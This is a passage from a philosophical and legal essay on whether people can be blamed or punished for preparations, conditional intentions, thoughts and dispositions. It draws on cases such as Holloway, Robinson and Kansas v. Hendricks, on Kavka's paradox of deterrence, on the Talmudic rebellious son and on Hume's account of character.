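The government's explanatory notes to the Act describe the gap that section 5 fills. An attempt must be more than merely preparatory, a conspiracy needs an agreement, and both need a specific offence. A man who works alone, has gathered materials for a bomb and has not yet chosen a target would escape both, but he is guilty under section 5. The notes give a similar example of someone who possesses items he could use for terrorism, but not immediately. Section 5 involves predicting further ahead than the other offences do, because the man working alone still has to choose a target, finish his preparations and be willing to act on the day.

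The word "any" gives section 5 a very wide reach. Paul (2014), in *Embarking on a Crime*, discusses Yaffe's example of Jones, a bank robber who thinks he is too weak for the job and eats an extra bowl of cereal that morning to build up his strength. Paul finds it a strain to say that Jones is attempting a robbery as he eats. But if Jones were planning a terrorist attack, his breakfast would seem to satisfy section 5, provided he ate it for the sake of the attack. A prosecutor could not prove that purpose from the cereal alone. Still, it is hard to see what Jones could be blamed for at breakfast except the intention with which he eats.

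### Whether he would have gone through with it

A person who is still preparing may change his mind. Hasnas (2012), in *Attempt, Preparation, and Harm*, considers a divorced man who travels to Chicago, where his ex-wife lives, collects a loaded gun from his late father's home and hides in the bushes outside her house. Through the window he sees her in the kitchen and a man he takes to be her lover bathing his small daughter, and he turns away. The next day a police officer finds the gun on him and arrests him. Hasnas assumes that he came intending to kill his ex-wife and the other man but never took the gun out while he was watching.

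In most American states the man has taken a substantial step, so a prosecutor could charge him with attempted murder, but Hasnas thinks the prosecutor almost certainly should not. Lawyers have long called the chance to repent before committing a crime a *locus poenitentiae*, and critics of wide offences complain that such offences remove it. The complaint is even stronger against offences of preparation. If the police had stopped this man on the road to Chicago, they would have found a gun and a real intention to kill, and nobody, including him, could have told them that he would turn away.

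One reply is that the accused is guilty of preparing a crime because of an intention he already had and a step he had already taken, so a conviction doesn't presuppose that he would have finished. Yaffe's counterfactual about trying supports this reply, since it concerns what a person would do if he did *not* change his mind. Paul points out that it can therefore be true of someone at the beginning of a crime even if he later gives up. For some hours the ex-husband was on his way to kill two people, even though he later turned away.

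This seems right, but it limits what the accused can be blamed for. If he can be blamed whether or not he would have killed anyone, he can't be blamed as though he would have. He is to blame for resolving to kill and for acting on that resolution. How much he is to blame may depend on how firm the resolution was, and early preparations are poor evidence of firmness. Paul mentions Brown, who bought rat poison to use on someone but has done nothing with it. Brown still has to find an occasion, put the poison in the food and watch someone eat it, and he may be relying, half knowingly, on the chance to stop. A man who is already pointing a gun has usually passed up most of his chances to reconsider.

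Paul goes further and holds that people who are merely preparing to commit a crime, or who abandon their plans at that stage, have done nothing that deserves a criminal sanction. Part of the reason, taken from Duff, is that the law should treat people as responsible agents and give them reasons to desist instead of coercing them. This reason mainly concerns how a state should treat its citizens. Paul expressly leaves open who deserves blame, and it would be odd if a man who bought poison to put in his wife's dinner deserved none.

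Hasnas's own objection concerns proof. A lovesick ex-husband might stand in the same bushes hoping only for a glimpse of his former wife, and he might behave exactly as the would-be killer does. Whether he goes free would depend on persuading a jury about what he was thinking. Hasnas cites *McQuirter v. State* (1953), in which an Alabama court upheld a Black man's conviction for attempted assault with intent to rape. The man had walked down a street behind a white woman, and the evidence of his thoughts was highly suspect. Hasnas would require conduct that would cause an average citizen who saw it the kind of alarm associated with the crime charged. This test would protect the lovesick man, but it is not designed to track blame, since it would also acquit the far more blameworthy would-be killer.

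### The carjackers who hoped not to shoot

In the cases so far, the accused expected to carry out his plan, but many plans include a step that the planner hopes to avoid. A *conditional intention* is an intention to do something if a certain condition is met, such as a burglar's intention to attack the householder if she wakes. Unlike Judge Counterfactual, the burglar has already decided what to do, although he may never have to do it.

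In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether such a decision counts as an intention in criminal law. According to the Department of Justice's brief, Teddy Arnold recruited his son, Vernon Lennon, in September 1994 to steal cars that the gang would take apart in Queens, New York. Lennon brought in Francois Holloway and David Valentine and showed them a revolver, and the three agreed to use a gun in the thefts. On 14 October, Lennon and Holloway followed Stanley Metzger until he parked opposite his home. Lennon pointed the revolver at him and said he was going to shoot, and Metzger gave up his keys. The next day they took Donna DiFranco's Toyota and Ruben Rodriguez's Mercedes in much the same way. Holloway punched Rodriguez in the face when he hesitated, but nobody fired a shot in any of the thefts.

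Federal law made it a crime to take a car from someone by violence or threats if the carjacker acted "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". Congress had added those words in 1994, replacing a requirement that the carjacker possess a firearm. Lennon pleaded guilty and testified for the government that the plan was to steal the cars without hurting the drivers, but that he would have used the gun if any of them had given him a "hard time". The trial judge told the jury that intent could be conditional, and that an intent to cause death or serious harm if the drivers refused to hand over their cars was enough. The jury convicted Holloway, who received concurrent sentences of 151 months for the carjackings and a further 45 years for using a firearm in them.

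The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, read the intent requirement as describing the carjacker's state of mind at the moment he demands or takes the car. On this reading, a man who points a gun at a driver, having decided to shoot her if she doesn't comply, has the forbidden intent at that moment, whatever she then does. Holloway argued that Congress would have added "if necessary" had it wanted to include such people. Stevens replied that those words would have excluded anyone who meant to kill the driver whether or not it was necessary. He added that Holloway's reading would exclude most of the conduct that Congress obviously meant to prohibit, since carjackers typically threaten violence to get the car without it.

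The majority relied on older cases too. In *People v. Connors* (1912), a union organiser in Illinois pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and stopped work. The worker obeyed, but the state's supreme court still upheld a conviction for assault with intent to murder. Stevens drew from such cases the principle that a defendant who intends to kill unless the victim meets a demand still has an intent to kill, if he had no right to make the demand. But a carjacker who was only bluffing, and would never have fired, lacks the intent that the statute requires, even though he has intimidated the driver.

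Justice Scalia dissented, mainly because he thought this is not what "intent" means. Someone with a seriously ill friend would say that he intends to go to the funeral if his friend dies, not "I intend to go to his funeral next week". In Scalia's view, nobody simply intends a result that depends on an event he hopes will not happen. He also thought the majority's reading would send juries into "would-a, could-a, should-a" land, where they would have to work out what the defendant planned to do in circumstances "he himself may not have come to focus upon". Congress could have avoided this by making it a crime to take a car under threat of death or serious injury. If the statute was unclear, Scalia added, the defendant should have had the benefit of the doubt. Justice Thomas wrote a shorter dissent. He accepted that some authorities supported conditional intent, but didn't think the usage was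 settled enough to presume that Congress knew of it.

Scalia is probably right about everyday English, but his point about the word does little to reduce the blame. Lennon had decided to shoot people who resisted him, and his hope that they wouldn't resist mitigates that only slightly. Another of Scalia's examples is harder for the majority. A man buys a little cocaine for himself and tells his wife not to worry about the cost, because he could always resell it in an emergency. Scalia thought that, under the majority's rule, this conditional intent would make the man guilty of possessing drugs with intent to distribute. But the man has said only that he *could* sell the cocaine. Unless he has also decided that he *would* sell it in an emergency, he has no conditional intention to sell, and the rule doesn't cover him.

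### Which conditions excuse

Section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, which the Supreme Court cited, sets a general rule for offences that require a particular purpose. The prosecution can rely on a conditional purpose "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil" that the offence exists to prevent.

The examples in the Department of Justice's brief illustrate this. A man who takes someone else's property, meaning to return it if his dying aunt leaves him a fortune, is a thief, because the owner loses the property unless the man becomes rich. A man who takes an object without knowing whose it is, intending to keep it only if it proves to be his own, is not a thief, because his condition rules out keeping anyone else's property. Similarly, a man who intends to have sex with an adult only if she consents has no intent to rape. The carjackers' condition doesn't excuse them in this way, because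 if the driver surrenders the car, they don't shoot her but have still committed the robbery the statute is meant to prevent.

Under the rule, it doesn't matter how likely the condition is to arise. Scalia imagined a Canadian who enlists in his country's army while in the United States, where it is a crime to enlist with intent to serve in armed hostility against that country. He intends to fight in all of Canada's wars, including any against the United States, though he neither expects nor hopes for one. That condition doesn't remove the harm, so the rule seems to treat him like an enemy recruit, though hardly anyone would blame him as much. A conditional intention can therefore deserve almost no moral blame if the condition is remote and the person has done nothing to make it more likely. Lennon made the condition more likely each time he pointed a gun at a driver and demanded the keys.

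### Conditions nobody has thought about

Stevens described what the government had to prove in two ways. One was that the defendant had the intent at the moment he demanded the car. The other was that he "would have at least attempted to seriously harm or kill the driver" if that had been necessary. The first describes a state of mind, and the second is a counterfactual. If Lennon told the truth, both were true of him, but one can be true without the other. A carjacker might decide to shoot anyone who resists and then lose his nerve when someone does, so he had the intention even though he wouldn't have fired. Another might have no intention to shoot anyone, because his victims have always obeyed and he never thinks about resistance. The counterfactual would still be true of him if he would fly into a rage and shoot a driver who laughed at him.

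The second carjacker illustrates a problem that Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler raised in *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* (1997), which the Supreme Court cited in *Holloway*. Almost every intention has conditions, and a person will have considered only a few of them. Suppose a woman plans to rob a bank tomorrow. She would call it off if the cashier turned out to be her sister, if it snowed heavily, or if she woke up with a fever, but she has thought of none of this. It would be strange to include all these exceptions in her plan. The list would be endless, and to know what she intended we would need to know what she would do in every possible situation, so her intention would be just a very large set of dispositions.

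It is better to count only what a person has already decided as part of her intention. A rough test is whether she would still have to make up her mind when the condition arose. By his own account, Lennon would not, because he only had to notice that a driver was resisting. The carjacker who flies into a rage would be deciding to shoot for the first time, and until then he has only a violent temper. Judge Counterfactual would also have to decide when the briber arrived. We can add a third judge, who decided years ago to accept any bribe she was offered. She hasn't taken a bribe or met a briber either, but she has chosen to sell her decisions, and people can blame her for that choice without relying on a claim about what she would have chosen.

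The test doesn't draw a sharp line. An experienced robber who has shot two drivers may carry his gun without thinking about what he will do if a driver resists, because he decided that long ago. There may be no clear answer to whether this is still a standing intention or has become a habit. It would help to know whether the policy still guides what he does, for instance whether he checks that the gun is loaded before he goes out. Scalia's worry about juries is serious here, because few such cases will have an accomplice who can testify about what the robber had decided, and the robber may not be sure himself.

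### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

The carjackers' conditional intention was wrong partly because it served a robbery. In 1978 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which the purpose is as good as it could be. Kavka's later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, presents it as the predicament of a nation, N, which fears a surprise nuclear attack and threatens to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the leaders who ordered the attack and keep them from dominating the world afterwards. But it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians, set back the whole world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout and smoke to destroy the human race. The argument can be set out in four premises:

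1. If the attack came, it would be wrong for N to retaliate.
2. It is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong.
3. N can probably prevent the attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, and probably can't prevent it otherwise.
4. When so much is at stake, it is right to do what is most likely to prevent the disaster.

From the first two it follows that N should not form the intention, and from the last two that it should.

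Someone could deny the first premise by appealing to the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out when deterrence fails. Even if he is right, the parallel claim about morality is hard to believe. Once the missiles have landed, there is no attack left to deter, and the people N would kill had no part in launching it.

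The third premise is factual and may be false of real nuclear powers. N's leaders could bluff, or they might need no definite intention, because an enemy facing a large arsenal can't safely assume that they will hold back. But a government has to train its officers to fire, and spies may discover a bluff. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), warns that not every case of deterrence produces the paradox, and that forming the intention might be wrong for independent reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to work. These doubts matter a great deal for defence policy, but the philosophical problem needs only one possible case in which nothing short of a real intention to retaliate would deter the enemy.

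Lewis's point about risk also affects the fourth premise. Let *p* be the chance of an attack if N has no intention to retaliate and *q* the chance if it has one, and let *A* and *R* be the harm of the attack and of the retaliation. If N would certainly carry out its threat, forming the intention lowers the expected harm only when

*pA* > *q*(*A* + *R*).

If the two harms are equal, the intention must cut the chance of an attack by more than half. With invented figures, a fall from 10% to 1% reduces the expected harm from 0.1*A* to 0.02*A*, while a fall from 10% to 6% raises it to 0.12*A*. Kavka's case requires a fall like the first. Even then, some moralists will say that good results never justify making oneself ready to massacre innocent people. They have to accept that N should make its own destruction much more likely in order to avoid having a wrongful intention.

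Philosophers call the second premise the Wrongful Intentions Principle. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), a doctoral thesis, states a version that covers conditional intentions, on which nobody may intend to do something in given circumstances if doing it in those circumstances would be wrong. Some critics of nuclear weapons reason this way. Gerald Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), mentions Anthony Kenny as someone who argues from the wrongness of using the weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, rejects the principle. An intention to do wrong usually makes the wrong more likely, which is a good reason to condemn it. But a deterrent intention also has effects that don't depend on anyone carrying it out, and if it succeeds, it prevents the situation in which N would act on it.

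Kavka's argument seems to defeat the principle as a rule about which intentions people may form. The principle is more defensible as a judgement on the intention itself. Someone who is ready to kill millions of innocent people is in a terrible state of mind, even if he got into it for an excellent reason. One can consistently praise him for bringing about that state and regret that he is in it.

A good person may be unable to form the intention to retaliate at all. Kavka illustrated the difficulty in 1983 with a puzzle about a toxin that makes people ill for a day. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink the toxin the following afternoon. She would receive the money before the time came to drink, and could keep it without drinking. Because she knows she will have no reason to drink, it is very hard for her to intend to. N's leaders face the same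 problem if they are rational and good, because they know that retaliating would be wrong.

Kavka concluded that such leaders can't form the intention as they are, and would first have to corrupt themselves, perhaps by cultivating a hatred of the enemy. If forming the intention is right, that also casts doubt on two familiar ideas: that the right act is always what a good person would do, and that it is always wrong to make oneself a worse person on purpose.

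A leader who did this would have given himself a murderous disposition. Ordinarily that would be the clearest case for blaming someone for a disposition, since he wouldn't have it by luck. But if Kavka is right, the leader acquired it by doing what he ought to have done, and it is hard to see what he did wrong unless he goes on to launch the missiles. Lennon can't use this defence. His readiness to shoot may also have made shooting less likely, if it made his threats more convincing, but he could have removed the danger altogether by leaving the drivers alone.

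## Punishing thoughts, conditions and dangerousness

Jones, who ate an extra bowl of cereal to build up his strength for a crime, had done something towards it. If he had made up his mind but stayed in bed, he would have committed no offence in England or the United States. Criminal lawyers explain this by the *act requirement*, the rule that nobody is guilty of a crime without some conduct. It protects people who only have wicked plans and people like Judge Counterfactual, who only have a bad disposition. They may escape punishment because they are not to blame, or because the state should not punish them even if they are.

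### An act or control

In its simplest form, the act requirement allows the state to punish people only for acts. Douglas Husak (2007), in *Rethinking the Act Requirement*, argues that this is false as a description of the law and unattractive as an ideal. Possession is a state rather than an act, since a man who bought socks years ago has not been performing acts of possession ever since. Yet New York has more than 150 possession offences, and hardly anyone would object to a ban on private possession of nuclear weapons. The Model Penal Code therefore has a looser version, on which liability must be "based on conduct that includes a voluntary act" or an omission. Someone who possesses drugs meets this condition if he knowingly acquired them or knew he had them for long enough to get rid of them.

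Husak objects that nobody has explained what "based on" means. He imagines a statute that makes it a crime to think that the Brooklyn Bridge should be destroyed during the morning rush hour. A clever lawyer could defend it by saying that each conviction is based on an act, such as attending a terrorist training camp. Something has gone wrong, but the Code's wording doesn't identify what. Husak also compares Dave, who buys marijuana knowingly, with Eric, who buys what he reasonably takes to be oregano. Convicting Eric would be unfair because he isn't culpable, not because of the act requirement, since both men acted.

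Husak tentatively suggests that the law should require control rather than an act. He borrows a case from Antony Duff in which a child playfully grabs a man's arm and swings it towards a valuable vase. The man could easily resist but doesn't, and the vase breaks. It is unclear whether he has acted, but he could have prevented the damage, and that seems enough to hold him responsible. Husak admits that he can't say exactly what control is or how much of it a person needs.

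Replacing the act requirement with a control requirement would make a large difference to whether thoughts can be punished. A woman who decides to rob a bank after weeks of reflection controls that decision about as well as she controls most of her acts, so a control requirement would not protect her. Traits are less clear. Judge Counterfactual can't stop being corrupt this afternoon by deciding to, though she may have had years in which she could have become more honest. If control is what matters, we would also need to know how she acquired the disposition and whether she could have lost it.

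### Whether an intention can deserve blame

In *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, Gabriel Mendlow (2018) argues that some intentions are blameworthy before anyone acts on them. If a woman finds out that her neighbour has resolved to kill her, she can resent him and demand that he give up the plan and apologise. These responses would be inappropriate if he had not wronged her. Mendlow adds that forming such an intention is dangerous, because it commits the neighbour to watching for an opportunity and taking it, and people are slow to reconsider their decisions. If he is competent and has the means to kill, he may be creating as much risk as a reckless driver.

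Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan (the Kimberly Kessler of the 1997 paper on unconsidered conditions) hold that an intending criminal is not culpable for anything until she unleashes a risk that she no longer fully controls. Someone who merely intends to kill can still remove the risk by changing her mind. Mendlow answers that changing one's mind is harder than flipping a switch, and that the neighbour wrongs the woman by aiming at her death even if he is too incompetent to endanger her. Mendlow's view seems stronger, because fear might explain why she locks her door but not why she thinks the neighbour owes her an apology. As Mendlow accepts, an intention may still usually deserve less blame than acting on it.

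### Proof, liberty and the chance to repent

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought that courts can't punish a bare intention because they can't search the heart. He still condemned such intentions, calling a fixed design to do an unlawful act "almost as heinous" as doing it. Mendlow doubts that intentions are always so hard to prove. People rely on statements of intention all the time, for example when a friend says she will come to lunch. In *Holloway*, prosecutors apparently proved the conditional intention to kill from Lennon's account of the plan alone. Still, a crime of pure intention would tempt the police to extract confessions, because they would lack other evidence. That is a good reason not to create such a crime, but it doesn't affect what the person deserves.

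The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected that if the law punished every improper thought, "all mankind would be criminals". H. L. A. Hart added that finding the guilty would require vast intrusions into private life. Mendlow replies that life would also be intolerable if the state punished every unkind act, which is a reason to punish few acts rather than none. Stephen's remark also assumes that most people have thoughts to be ashamed of. A narrower appeal to liberty relies on free speech, but Jordan Wallace-Wolf points out in *Think Again* that this argument protects beliefs much better than intentions. People need to be free to hold beliefs in order to exchange them sincerely, whereas an intention to break the law aims at action.

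Duff argues that the state should reason with an intending criminal and leave him the chance to repent. Paul used this argument against punishing preparation, and it applies even more strongly to a bare intention. Mendlow objects that if the intention is already a serious wrong, the man has had his chance. It also isn't clearly respectful to doubt the resolve of someone who has firmly made up his mind. Duff suggested in correspondence that an intention is only a *derivative* wrong, wrong because of the further wrong it aims at. But the same is true of an attempt, and almost everyone thinks the state may punish attempts. Even if Duff's argument limits what the state may do, it doesn't clear the intending criminal of blame, because he can only repent of something that was already wrong.

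### Mendlow's argument from mental integrity

Mendlow wants to explain why punishing a thought would wrong the thinker even if the thought were dangerous, wicked and easy to prove. His argument has two premises:

1. The state may punish a type of wrong only if it may, in principle, use force to stop that wrong simply because it is wrong.
2. The state may never use force to stop a thought simply because the thought is wrong.

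It follows that the state may not punish thoughts. Mendlow calls the first premise the Enforceability Constraint. He can find no crime that the state may punish but may never forcibly interrupt. The police may, for example, take stolen goods from a thief's hands as well as arrest him. The constraint requires only that force be permissible in principle. Suppose a man is making methamphetamine in a treehouse, and the police can stop him only by felling the tree, which would paralyse him. They may not fell it, but the state may still punish him. Felling it would violate his right not to be paralysed, and he has no right to make the drug.

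The second premise rests on a right of *mental integrity*, a right to be free from direct and forcible interference with one's mind. Mendlow imagines a device that could reliably detect a malevolent intention and remove it without other damage. He thinks using it on someone merely because his intention was wicked would still violate this right, since the contents of a person's mind largely determine who he is. The right can give way to other needs. American courts allow prison doctors to medicate a seriously mentally ill prisoner against his will if he is dangerous and the treatment is in his medical interest, but the justification is safety rather than punishment. Similarly, the police may badly hurt a gunman to make him drop his gun, but no court may sentence him to the same pain afterwards.

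Both premises are open to challenge. *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019) agrees that the powers to punish and to control are connected, but argues that Mendlow has the connection backwards. If the state may control only what it may punish, a ban on mind control doesn't imply a ban on punishing thoughts. Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* responds to critics who find the right to mental integrity superfluous, because more familiar rights already provide the same protection, or too demanding, because people constantly influence one another's minds. Mendlow concedes that he has no complete account of which influences the right forbids. Schools, for example, change children's beliefs, and a police officer who asks a question puts thoughts into someone's head.

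Even if the argument succeeds, it gives immunity from punishment to people who deserve blame. Mendlow compares this immunity to a diplomat's, though he thinks it rests on justice to the thinker and not on policy. The immunity would probably extend to character, because a person's traits are at least as much a part of who she is as her passing intentions. In a later essay, *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020), Mendlow argues that punishment should always target the criminal action and never the accompanying mental state as a separate wrong. This view is awkward for very early offences of preparation. If Jones's breakfast is harmless apart from what he hopes to do afterwards, a long sentence for eating it looks like punishment for the hope.

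### Addiction, drunkenness and sleeping outdoors

In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court considered whether a state could punish a person for a condition. A California law made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", with a minimum of 90 days in jail. A Los Angeles police officer had seen scars and needle marks on Lawrence Robinson's arms. The judge told the jury it could convict him either for the act of using narcotics or for the "status" of being an addict. The California courts read the law as allowing the state to prosecute an addict at any time before he reformed, even if he had never used or possessed drugs in California.

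The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to two, holding that the law imposed cruel and unusual punishment in violation of the Eighth Amendment. Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, treated addiction as an illness that people can contract innocently, and compared punishing it to jailing someone for having a common cold. Justice Harlan agreed with the result for a different reason. He was not prepared to say that California had to regard addiction as an illness. But he thought that addiction by itself was no more than a compelling propensity to use narcotics, so the jury had been free to punish Robinson for "a bare desire to commit a criminal act". Harlan's reason is broader than Stewart's, because it covers dispositions in general and not only those for which the person is probably not to blame.

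*Robinson v. California* (1962) left it unclear whether states were barred from punishing people who had committed no act, or from punishing people for what they can't help. The question came up again in *Powell v. Texas* (1968). Leroy Powell, an alcoholic with a long record of similar convictions, was fined $50 for being drunk in public. He argued that his drunkenness was an involuntary result of his condition. The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Marshall, writing for four of the five, said that *Robinson* prevented states only from punishing "a mere status", and Powell had gone out in public drunk. Justice White, who supplied the fifth vote, thought that if a state can't punish an irresistible compulsion, it can't easily punish someone for yielding to it. He still voted to uphold the conviction because Powell had not shown that he was unable to stay off the streets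 when he drank.

The Supreme Court adopted Marshall's reading in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024). Grants Pass, an Oregon city of about 38,000 people, had banned camping on public property. The city fined people for early violations and could then bar them from a park. Anyone who defied that order risked up to 30 days in jail. About 600 residents were homeless, and the only shelter had fewer than 140 beds, according to The Regulatory Review's *Supreme Court Allows Cities to Punish Homelessness*. Homeless residents argued that the city was punishing them for something they couldn't avoid. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the laws punished actions and not a status, since they applied equally to a backpacker on holiday or a student camping in protest. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that people with nowhere else to go have to sleep somewhere. The majority did not overrule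 *Robinson*, although Justice Thomas thought it was wrong.

Under these decisions, the Constitution protects an addict who has done nothing from punishment, but it doesn't protect someone who sleeps in a park because every shelter bed is full, even though that person may be entirely blameless. The Court did not deny this. It left most questions of moral culpability to legislatures and other legal defences, so its distinction between status and conduct tells us little about blame. A rule that requires an act can stop the state from punishing someone who has carefully resolved to kill, while still letting it punish a person who had no real choice.

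### Detention without blame

Stewart said in *Robinson* that a state could still force addicts to have treatment, even by confining them. The Constitution thus forbids a day in jail for addiction but allows a longer stay in hospital, so the two kinds of confinement must have different justifications. *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) tested the limits of that distinction.

Leroy Hendricks had a long history of sexually abusing children. In 1994, when he was about to leave prison after serving nearly ten years for offences against two boys, Kansas used a new law to keep him confined. The law applied to people convicted of, or charged with, a sexually violent offence if a mental abnormality or personality disorder made them likely to commit more. Hendricks testified that he couldn't control the urge to molest children when he was under stress, and that only his death would guarantee that he never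 did so again. A jury found that he met the test, and the judge committed him to state custody.

Hendricks argued that Kansas was punishing him twice for the same crimes. The Supreme Court rejected this argument five to four. Justice Thomas wrote that the commitment was civil and did not aim at retribution or deterrence. Kansas had used Hendricks's past crimes only as evidence of his disorder and of the danger he posed. The law could apply to people acquitted by reason of insanity, it required no proof of criminal intent, and it entitled Hendricks to release once he was no longer dangerous. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that a state that really wanted to treat Hendricks would have started earlier. He pointed out that Kansas gave Hendricks no treatment until after his release date from prison, and only inadequate treatment after that.

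The principle behind Thomas's opinion is sound, whether or not Kansas followed it. Punishment expresses condemnation of something a person has done and should be in proportion to what he deserves, whereas preventive detention responds to what he is likely to do. Detention resembles quarantine, which a state may impose on a traveller with a dangerous infection without suggesting that she did anything wrong. It should therefore be no harsher than safety requires and should end when the danger ends, even if the person is wicked. Punishment should end when he has served what he deserves, even if he is still dangerous.

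Kansas convicted Hendricks as someone responsible for his conduct, then detained him as someone who couldn't control it. These claims are in some tension, though both can be true if self-control comes in degrees, and in 2002 the Supreme Court required proof of serious difficulty in controlling behaviour, not of total inability. But the weaker Hendricks's control was, the less he deserved his criminal sentence.

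Predictions can also be wrong. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 prisoners would commit another serious offence, and that a test correctly classifies 80% of those who would and 80% of those who wouldn't. It will mark 80 of the first group and 180 of the second as dangerous, so more than two-thirds of the people it marks would not have committed another serious offence. A government that detains all 260 can't claim that each of them deserves it. It has to show that the danger justifies detaining a group of people most of whom are harmless, and that nothing milder would work. Mendlow sees no objection in principle to detaining someone based on his thoughts alone if a state could show this, but he doubts that any state could. He notes that American laws on sexually violent predators require proof of earlier violent conduct, not just a proclivity.

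### The rebellious son

A much older legal tradition took prediction further. Under Deuteronomy 21, parents are to bring a stubborn and rebellious son, a glutton and a drunkard, before the elders of the town, whose men are to stone him to death. The rabbis of the Mishnah, a code of Jewish law from about 200 CE, explained this severe penalty for minor misconduct by saying that the son is "judged on account of his end", and that it is better for him to die innocent than guilty (Sanhedrin 8:5). According to the Talmud, which comments on the Mishnah, he would eventually use up his father's money, find that he couldn't satisfy the appetites he had acquired, and rob travellers at the crossroads.

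The rabbis attached so many conditions to the law that it could hardly ever apply. The son had to be within a short period at the start of puberty. He had to steal from his father, eat a set quantity of meat and drink a set quantity of wine, and do so away from his father's property. Both parents had to want the prosecution, and neither could be lame, blind, deaf, mute or missing a hand. A court of three had to flog him for a first offence, and a court of 23 could condemn him only if he did it again. One rabbi in the Talmud required the parents to be alike in voice, appearance and height. According to one opinion there, no such case had ever occurred or ever would, and the law existed only for people to study. Another rabbi disagreed and said he had sat on the grave of such a son.

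The Talmud also contains the opposite principle, that people are judged only by their deeds at the time. It comes from the Genesis story of Ishmael, whom God saves from dying of thirst. In a rabbinic retelling, the angels protest that Ishmael's descendants will leave Israelites to die of thirst. God asks whether Ishmael is righteous or wicked now. They answer that he is righteous, and God says he judges people only as they are at the moment. Some later commentators reconciled the two passages by saying that the rebellious son had already started on the path to his crimes, while Ishmael had not. On that reading, the son is more like someone preparing a crime than like Judge Counterfactual, though the son has no plan to rob anyone.

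The Mishnah doesn't blame the son for the robberies. If he dies innocent, he can't deserve death for crimes he hasn't committed, and his theft and gluttony don't deserve it either. His execution is a precaution, supposedly for his own good as well as other people's. The objection is that killing a boy is a monstrous precaution against something he may never do. The next passage applies the same phrase to a burglar who tunnels into a house. The Talmud explains that the burglar expects the owner to resist and is ready to kill him if he does, so the owner may kill the burglar first. The permission lapses if it is perfectly clear that the burglar would not kill. This precaution is much easier to defend, because the danger is immediate and the burglar has created it.

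A disposition can therefore justify a precaution without being a ground for blame. Precautions depend on how likely the harm is, which depends on opportunity as well as character. If Judge Counterfactual retired to an island with no courts, nobody would need protection from her, but she would deserve as much blame as before. Conversely, a driver who develops epilepsy should lose his licence although he has done nothing wrong. A minister who learned about the judge could move her, on the same salary and without reproaching her, to a post where nobody would want to bribe her. He would need good evidence that she would take a bribe, but he wouldn't need to decide whether she was blameworthy for being disposed to take one.

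## Blame for character and attitudes

Some philosophers think Judge Counterfactual deserves reproach for her corruption, not just a transfer to a harmless post. They hold that people can be to blame for what they are like, or for what they feel and value, as well as for what they do. David Hume gave the most influential argument for tying blame to character, but it may support this view less than it first appears to.

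### Hume on acts and what lasts

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume observed that actions are "by their very nature temporary and perishing". By the time anyone blames a thief, the theft is over. But people blame the thief and not just the theft, so something must still connect him with it. Hume thought that only a lasting feature of the thief's character could connect them. If the theft came from nothing "durable or constant" in him, it might be a bad act, but he would not be responsible for it.

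Kauppinen (2015), in *Character and Blame in Hume and Beyond*, condenses this into what he calls the Character Thesis, that blame targets a person's character as shown in her bad thoughts, words and actions. He finds three supports for it in Hume. First, Hume's theory of the emotions treats blame as a faint kind of hatred. People come to hate someone when they associate her with something painful, and an act that came from her only by chance doesn't create that association. Second, blame can deter and reform, which makes little sense if there is no lasting trait to change. Third, Hume thought that accidents and mistakes excuse people because they show that the harm did not come from a defect of character.

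The excuses are Hume's best evidence, but they have another explanation. A man who knocks over a vase by accident didn't choose to break it, so someone who thinks people are to blame only for their choices will excuse him too. The premise that acts perish also proves less than Hume needed. Borrowing money takes a moment, but the borrower may owe it for years because of what he did, whatever his character. Pamela Hieronymi similarly suggests that, until somebody apologises, a past wrong stands as a claim that it is acceptable to treat the victim that way, which the victim has reason to go on rejecting.

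Kauppinen discusses three challenges to Hume. The most obvious is that people don't choose their traits, which are largely a matter of constitutive luck. Hume answers that blame doesn't require voluntary control, and that choice matters only because a chosen act usually reflects who someone is. He thought moralists stress what is voluntary because praise and blame can change it, while ordinary people blame whatever displeases them. This position is consistent, but Hume's list of blameable qualities includes credulity and lack of order, which many people would call faults in a colleague without thinking that he was to blame for them.

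Luck in results is harder for Hume to explain. In Adam Smith's example, two men each carelessly throw a stone over a wall, and one of the stones kills someone. Their characters may be identical, so Hume must say they are equally to blame, yet people punish the killer more. Kauppinen admits that this is awkward for a theory that claims to describe ordinary practice, but he sets the problem aside because most other theories share it. But the challenge is weaker than he allows, since most of the people in Kneer and Machery's experiments who compared a lucky and an unlucky mother blamed them equally.

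Out-of-character acts raise the third problem. Kauppinen once swore at strangers in New York's Penn Station who had pushed an elderly woman in a wheelchair into a lift ahead of him, leaving no room for his pram. If he is normally kind, Hume seems unable to blame him. One reply is that he was already disposed to act this way, since a kinder man would have kept his temper even on a bad day. George Sher objects that almost everyone is disposed to do almost any kind of bad act in some conceivable situation, so this reply would make everyone blameworthy. Kauppinen answers that, under the Character Thesis, people are to blame only for defects that they manifest. If somebody demolished Penn Station, people who would have been mean only there might never show it, and so would not be to blame.

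On this answer, Judge Counterfactual is also blameless, so long as her corruption has never shown itself even in her thoughts. Hume might have blamed her, though. He wrote that "virtue in rags is still virtue", and that a good man keeps our love even in a dungeon where he can no longer act on his goodness. By the same reasoning, a vice that someone never has the chance to act on should still be a vice. But readers naturally imagine that Hume's prisoner showed his goodness before he went to the dungeon, whereas the judge has never shown her corruption.

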